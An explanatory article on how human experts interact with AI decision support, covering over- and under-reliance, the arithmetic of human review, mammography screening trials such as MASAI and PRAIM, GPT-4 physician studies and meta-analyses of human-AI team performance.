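# Human experts working with AI decision support: how it changes their judgement and whether they catch its errors

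## What decision support is and how a reviewed recommendation can go wrong

Decision support is software that gives a professional a recommendation, a score, an alert or a draft, while the professional makes the final decision. Radiologists use it to read scans, court staff to check filings, and child-welfare workers to decide which reports of harm need an investigation. Some systems apply fixed rules or statistical formulas. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT or Claude, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language.

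AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes a shift among clinicians who use such systems "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". They accept, reject or revise what the software produces instead of writing the diagnosis or the letter from scratch. Patients then depend on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong, and AHRQ warns that people do not always review well.

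### How the advice reaches the expert

Usually, the reviewer sees the case and the machine's advice on the screen together. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 studies, this pattern accounts for 67 of the 131 interaction sequences catalogued. One example comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff check as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, meaning judgment against a defendant who never responded. They have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an LLM-based assistant that they designed with the court's judges and attorneys and tested on 66 law students. For each legal requirement, the assistant displays "satisfied" or "not satisfied" beside a quotation from the filing, and the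 reviewer decides with both in view.

A second opinion comes after the expert has committed to an answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments this way. Experienced players first agreed on an answer among themselves, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Trivia is very different from medicine, but a radiologist could follow the same order by writing down a finding before opening the machine's. Deciding twice takes longer, but it leaves a record of what the humans would have answered unaided.

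Other systems show no alert until they detect a likely error. Prescribing software, for instance, may interrupt a doctor only when the dose just entered conflicts with the patient's record. The doctor may then take the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription is sound, when the software may have missed a problem.

Risk scores help people sort cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-maltreatment hotline where staff saw an algorithm's estimate of risk while deciding which calls to screen in. A screening programme can also use a score to decide how many readers examine each scan, sending low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two.

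The software may also do the work and leave the expert to approve it. For example, it may draft a reply to a patient's message, which the clinician then edits and sends. The clinician can accept part of the draft and change the rest, because a single sentence can be wrong in an otherwise sound reply.

### Four outcomes and their names

Any single recommendation is either right or wrong, and the expert either accepts or rejects it.

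| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the expert may replace a right answer with a wrong one |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The expert stops the error, and corrects it if the replacement is right |

Over-reliance and under-reliance are standard terms, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses them in this sense. How often people agree with a machine reveals little about either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds of cases. They score 100% if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they reject only correct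 ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to neglect evidence against it. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks where the automation involved no AI. Automation bias is only one explanation of over-reliance. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis might also have made the same mistake alone. For that reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that we cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer agrees with the machine's advice.

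Algorithm aversion, by contrast, produces under-reliance. It is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when the person knows the machine is more accurate.

These terms build on older ones. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called voluntarily switching automation on or off "use", relying on it too much "misuse", and neglecting it "disuse". The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation when they let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills provided an example of disuse when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

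Sensitivity and specificity are terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a problem that a person or machine flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that they correctly let pass. The court study shows why researchers report both. For defects serious enough to bar a judgment, Worledge and colleagues found that unaided students rejected 73% of the invalid cases and accepted 82% of the valid ones, while students with the assistant rejected 82% and accepted 91%. Overall accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. But only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect, so the higher sensitivity reflects one extra case caught. A reviewer who approved everything would have had a sensitivity of zero but an accuracy of 94.6%, higher than either group. The court itself likewise rejected none of the 92 requests in one of the study's samples, although six had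 such a defect.

### The arithmetic of review

Three quantities fix the accuracy of a machine with a human reviewer. Machine accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases the machine gets right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of its errors that the reviewer notices and puts right. The false override rate, *w*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The team is right wherever a correct output survives review and wherever the reviewer repairs a wrong one:

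team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review therefore improves on the machine only if the repairs, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, *aw*. Dividing both sides by *w*(1 − *a*) gives the condition

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. The reviewer's ratio of catches to false overrides has to exceed those odds. The results over 1,000 cases are as follows.

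| Machine alone | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors repaired | Correct outputs spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 85.0% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| 99% | 40% | 2% | 4 | about 20 | 97.4% |

The same reviewer, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs, raises the weaker machine's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but lowers the stronger machine's by 1.6. The reviewer breaks even when the machine is about 95.2% accurate, where correct outputs outnumber errors 20 to 1. With the 99% machine, even a reviewer who caught every error would reduce accuracy to 98.0% by wrongly overriding 2% of correct outputs. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would improve on that machine only by wrongly overriding fewer than about one in 250 of its correct outputs. As machines become more accurate, avoiding false overrides becomes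 more important than catching errors.

Reviewing a very good machine may still be worthwhile, because the formula counts all mistakes alike and they rarely do equal harm. If letting a machine error through does five times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the reviewer in the last row does slightly more good than harm, with four repairs worth 20 against a loss of 19.8. The values of *c* and *w* also change with the machine. Experts may learn to override a better machine less often, which lowers *w*. They may also stop checking its output. AHRQ warns that clinicians can become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and that would lower *c*. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

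Results from Jakubik and colleagues fit the condition closely. They asked lay people to judge loan applications with a machine that was right in eight of twelve cases, so the odds of it being right were 2 to 1. Where participants adopted 81.6% of the correct recommendations, their accuracy was 66.1%. Their false override rate was 18.4%, and the formula implies a catch rate of about 35%. The ratio of catch rate to false override rate was therefore 1.9, slightly below the 2 they needed to match the machine, and their accuracy was slightly below the machine's 66.7%.

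Schoeffer and colleagues showed in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (2023) that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, following it more often raises their expected accuracy. Suppose that a system's yes-or-no recommendations are right 90% of the time and reviewers override them at random. If they override 20% of the recommendations, the team is right 74% of the time. If they override 5%, it is right 86% of the time. The reviewers' judgement has not improved, so a higher team score after, say, a training course does not establish that they have become better at finding errors.

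### Noticing an error and correcting it

To catch an error, a reviewer has to suspect the output and then replace it with a correct one. Someone who notices 60% of the machine's errors and corrects two-thirds of those has a catch rate of 40%. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. When there are more possible answers, the reviewer can still choose wrongly. For example, a doctor may rightly doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia and then settle on another wrong diagnosis.

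Effort can deter reviewers both from checking a recommendation and from correcting it. The time and effort needed to check a recommendation independently is called the verification cost. The Los Angeles assistant provides quotations to reduce it, because reading one cited line is faster than searching some 55 pages. Correcting a recommendation also takes effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra work. An organisation can add to this effort by requiring permission. At the child-maltreatment hotline, some overrides needed a supervisor's approval, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were still less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk.

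### Better than what?

People who disagree about whether decision support works are often using different baselines. They may compare the team of expert and machine with the unaided expert, the machine alone, or the better of the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement on the unaided human "augmentation" and an improvement on both the human alone and the machine alone "synergy". Synergy is more commonly called complementarity.

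An experiment that they discuss gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, one could truthfully report either that AI raised human accuracy by 14 points or that human involvement lowered the AI's accuracy by 4. Only the bird task produced complementarity. Comparing the team only with the AI can also mislead. If the bird team had scored 78%, it would have beaten the AI but done worse than people without help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "impairment".

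The people in the hotel task probably had useful knowledge. If human and machine errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 12% of the reviews, and a team that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 88%. The actual team scored 69%. In the bird task, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 95%, and the team came close to it. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

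Human and AI errors are seldom fully independent, and the more they overlap, the less there is to gain from combining the two answers. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) define a human and an AI as complementary if some rule for combining their answers and confidence levels is more accurate than either alone. They show within their model that no such rule exists once the correlation between human and AI errors passes a threshold. Their result doesn't cover discussion that produces a new answer. Gor and colleagues report that in the trivia tournaments, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases in which neither the players nor the AI teammates had it at first.

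Across many experiments, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of the human and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above humans alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar gaps of 0.53 above and 0.35 below in newer studies of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of their 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI working alone. The right comparison depends on the available alternative. If the law requires a human decision, the natural baseline is the unaided expert. An institution that could let the machine decide needs to know what the reviewer adds.

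There are five competing views of AI decision support. Advocates hold that an expert with AI decides better than the same expert without it. Others reply that where AI makes better decisions than experts, the experts mostly make its recommendations worse, so it should decide alone. Sceptics of oversight regard human review as a weak safeguard because people tend to approve what they were supposed to check. A fourth view is that relying on AI may gradually erode skill, either through deskilling, where professionals lose a skill because they stop using it, or through never-skilling, where they fail to acquire it because AI did the work during their training. Either would make them weaker reviewers. Finally, many who build and study these systems believe that the result depends on design, including when the advice appears, how it looks and what training the reviewer has had.

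## The case that experts do better with AI than without it

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, uses the term "augmented intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" to stress that software should assist doctors, not replace them. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it. Many researchers who test these systems agree. "It's not about replacing humans with machines," said Stefan Herzog of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

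Supporters argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. They add that the expert often knows things about a case that the machine doesn't. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, give the example of a doctor who happens to find a two-centimetre nodule in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be best for someone with only a short time to live. In breast screening, a radiologist may recall a woman for more tests because she has reported a lump. Software that examines only the images can't take that into account.

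Another reason to keep a human in charge is that someone has to answer for the decision. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet existing legal requirements, whereas the legal position of AI that reads scans alone is uncertain. This reason applies even if the human adds nothing to accuracy, so accuracy trials cannot confirm or refute it, but they can test whether the expert and the machine correct each other.

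### The MASAI trial

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

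In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also provided marks showing suspicious areas, which the radiologists switched on after a first look at the images. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

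Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to use the bias that a score introduces. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, after the screening found nothing.

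| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

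Radiologists in the AI group therefore found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether screening with AI was worse than screening without it by more than a preset margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening passed because even 18% more is within the margin. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

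Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), calls the difference nonsignificant. The design makes sense for a programme that is short of radiologists and mainly wants to know whether it can nearly halve their reading without missing many more cancers. The acceptable increase is a value judgement. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women.

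The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not show how much patients benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance explains the gap, without AI the other 65 would have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Early detection can save a life if a cancer is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, reporting that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer was no more common in the AI group. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

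### What the radiologists added

MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening programme, which differed in how many radiologists read each scan, what scores and marks they saw, and what instructions they had about whom to recall. The trial cannot separate the effects of these differences. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it does not show that the radiologists' review improved on the software's decisions. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers said that the study does not support replacing professionals, because the procedure still needs at least one radiologist. That is true, but the study also provides no evidence against replacing them, for the same reason.

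Figures from Lång and colleagues on the first 39,996 women in the AI group suggest that the radiologists' most visible contribution was to dismiss false alarms. The software gave its top score to 2,875 women. Radiologists recalled 416 of them, sparing more than 2,400 a recall, and found 208 cancers. They found another 36 cancers among women with lower scores, but only six of those were among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7.

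The figures make the radiologists look somewhat better than they were, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if a radiologist recalled the woman, so any cancers they wrongly dismissed are missing. In the full trial, they recalled 38.9% of the women whom the software placed at extra-high risk, despite being instructed to recall nearly all of them. They were clearly not approving everything the software flagged, but the percentage alone does not show that they dismissed the right women.

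Other studies have tested AI alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan, and its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. No radiologist in this comparison had the AI's help, so it cannot show what a radiologist's review of the AI's output would add either.

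The software used in MASAI has also improved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. That leaves radiologists fewer cancers to find among the lower scores.

### PRAIM and its safety net

The German PRAIM study provides more direct evidence that a machine's advice can improve an expert's judgement. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every scan. The AI software tagged 57% of the scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for scans it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without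 any marks. If they judged it unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert showing the suspicious area, and they could change their decision or dismiss the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In each case a radiologist had been ready to clear the scan. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, which may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have spotted some of them. It is also not yet clear how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts were correct.

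Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar. But the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software, so the comparison was not randomised. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal quickly and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which gave the AI group an easier mix. To correct for this, the researchers reweighted the scans by tag and by the radiologists who read them. The result held up in several further checks, but unlike randomisation, reweighting cannot balance differences that nobody measured. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

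In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, about one in 95, had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, which made up more than half of the total, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. The benefit of AI support therefore depended very little on radiologists reviewing those scans.

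### Doctors with GPT-4

Treatment decisions often have no single right answer, which might make it harder for AI to help with them. Goh and colleagues gave 92 American doctors an hour to work through up to five written cases, adapted from real patients and revealed in stages. Half the doctors could use GPT-4, the LLM that then powered ChatGPT, alongside their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for every reasonable element of an answer.

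Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points. Doctors with GPT-4 also did better on questions that depended on the details of the individual case, where they might have been expected to need the least help. They spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points. Wrong suggestions cost no points, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether GPT-4 misled any doctors. A reviewer who separately rated the potential for harm found little difference between the groups.

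GPT-4 working alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. That figure comes from only 25 GPT-4 answers, and the doctors using it could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points worse to 7 points better than GPT-4 alone. The trial supports the claim that doctors do better with AI than without it, but gives no evidence that doctors with AI do better than AI alone. The 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed usually showed the same pattern. Written cases may understate what a doctor can add, because everything the doctor knows about the patient is in text that the AI can read too.

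### Pooling different mistakes

The best evidence that people and LLMs complement each other comes from a study in which neither saw the other's answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from physicians, many of them ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and asked five LLMs for similar lists. To combine the lists, they gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and gave more weight to answers from more accurate sources.

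Suppose that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and that all sources count equally.

| | Physician | First LLM | Second LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (1 point) | Pneumonia | Pericarditis | Heart failure |
| Second place (½ point) | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism |

All three put a different wrong diagnosis first, so each of those gets only one point and pulmonary embolism wins with one and a half. If all three had put pneumonia first, it would have won by three points to one and a half. Pooling works when people make different mistakes but agree on the right answer. A diagnosis can go wrong in thousands of ways, so there is plenty of room for their mistakes to differ.

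Depending on the model, an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that the LLM missed, and usually ranked it first. The LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so adding a physician made the combined diagnoses more varied than adding another LLM did. This explains how a physician could improve the combined answer even though four of the five LLMs outperformed the average physician. Pairing one physician with one LLM gave better results than either alone.

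Physicians and LLMs had the same text, so these gains came from the two making different mistakes, not from physicians knowing more about the patient. It is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to a clinic. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on the benefit in practice. Their five LLMs, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from early 2024 or before. Adding physicians helped the best of these LLMs least, so physicians may well add less to today's much stronger models.

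A doctor who sees an LLM's answer also has to decide whether to defer to it, unlike a doctor whose answer is combined with the LLM's by a formula. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI, drawing on ten existing datasets for tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. A human still endorsed every final answer, so someone could be held responsible for it.

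In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI advice, the advice raised the accuracy of weak, middling and strong performers alike. But having the person and the AI answer separately, with a tie-breaker for disagreements, was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The difference came from how disagreements were resolved. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People who saw the advice switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71%. In about 13 more of every 100, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People who saw the advice kept their correct answer in 80% of these cases, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. Across these roughly 34 disagreements, advice gave the right result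 in about 17 or 18, and tie-breaking in about 21.

The comparison somewhat favours tie-breaking because it brought in a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage may come simply from having another human opinion. Tie-breaking also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. When people who could barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones broke the ties, the method did worse than some versions of AI advice with an explanation.

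## The case for letting the machine decide where it is the better judge

The argument that a machine should decide alone where it judges better than the expert is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave or how an illness will develop. An expert can weigh the facts mentally (the clinical method), or a formula can combine them by fixed rules (the statistical method). *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers prisoners who have served half of their maximum sentence. The board could rely on its own impression of each prisoner or on a formula that uses facts such as age and past convictions.

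Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the methods, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. A meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies. According to Meehl's later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. The two methods were roughly equal in about half of the studies, and the formulas' average advantage was about 10%. A formula is usually much cheaper than an expert, which is a reason to use it even when the two do equally well.

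In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained why experts do no better than formulas. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's answer varies with tiredness and recent experience. Many experts also never find out whether their predictions came true, so they can't learn which facts to give the most weight.

### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, but it is too rare for the formula to include.

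An expert who overruled a formula only for strong reasons would improve on it. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts find too many exceptions, so more of their changes to the formula's conclusions are wrong than right.

Some recent medical data show the same problem. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven datasets in which clinicians gave a yes-or-no answer, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The last two columns of the table below count the times clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

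| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
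| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. Seeing the AI's answer helped them, but always adopting it would have helped more. In the other three tasks, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and their final decisions after seeing its answer were more accurate than either alone.

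Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in those four tasks kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so they corrected the AI too often. The researchers simulated the AI's advice in five of the seven studies, and clinicians may respond differently to a system they know from daily work.

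### The pattern across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, which yielded 370 measured effects. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so they converted every result into a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

A small correction is then needed because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below the comparison.

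On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but the result depended on which partner was better. Teams outperformed both partners when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Even in the second case, people did much better with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.74).

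In more than 95% of these systems a human made the final decision, so the −0.54 is close to a direct measure of how much performance suffers under human control when the AI is the better judge. But it averages very different experiments, some of which tested doctors and others students or online workers. Nearly all the variation between results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital or court. The type of task also mattered. The estimated effect was negative when teams chose among set options (*g* of −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the positive estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

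*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the average result is disappointing because researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn.

Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

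The evidence on LLMs is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with an LLM scored 4.9 percentage points higher on average than those without. Because there is so little data, the predicted range for a new setting is wide, from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians working with it did not always outperform it.

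### Why good advice failed to help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated what goes wrong when experts combine an AI's judgement with their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, none of which the AI had. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

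The AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not make them more accurate, whereas the clinical history did. Radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, which is a reason to keep them involved. They did take the AI's predictions into account, moving their own estimates towards them. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when they were uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

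Extra information should never harm someone who reasons perfectly, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has the disease. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. In the model, a radiologist who sees the AI's score forms a weighted sum:

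new log-odds = *h* × (log-odds from own reading) + *m* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a score is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The radiologist must calculate it for patients whose scans look like this one, because the score adds less information if they have already seen what produced it. A perfect reasoner gives both terms a weight of 1.

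The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*m* smaller than *h*), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

For example, suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%, a log-odds of −1.39. The AI gives a high score. Among all patients, a score that high is 16 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. But the score mostly reflects the same shadow, and among patients in whom a radiologist has already noticed one, it is only twice as common in those with the disease. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77 and that of 2 is 0.69.

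| How the radiologist uses the score | New log-odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | −1.39 + 0.69 = −0.70 | 33% |
| Gives it half weight | −1.39 + ½ × 0.69 = −1.04 | 26% |
| Treats it as independent | −1.39 + 2.77 = 1.38 | 80% |
| Makes both mistakes | −1.39 + ½ × 2.77 = 0 | 50% |

If further tests are worthwhile only above 40%, this patient does not need them. The radiologist would have decided correctly without the AI, but decides wrongly after making both mistakes. Giving the score half weight is less serious, because 26% is still closer to the correct 33% than the original 20% was. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in general, underweighting alone wastes some of the AI's information but still leaves the radiologist better off with it, while counting the same evidence twice can leave them worse off.

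They then calculated who should read each case, given the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best read by a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The argument for keeping radiologists and AI separate therefore depends on mistakes that training might reduce.

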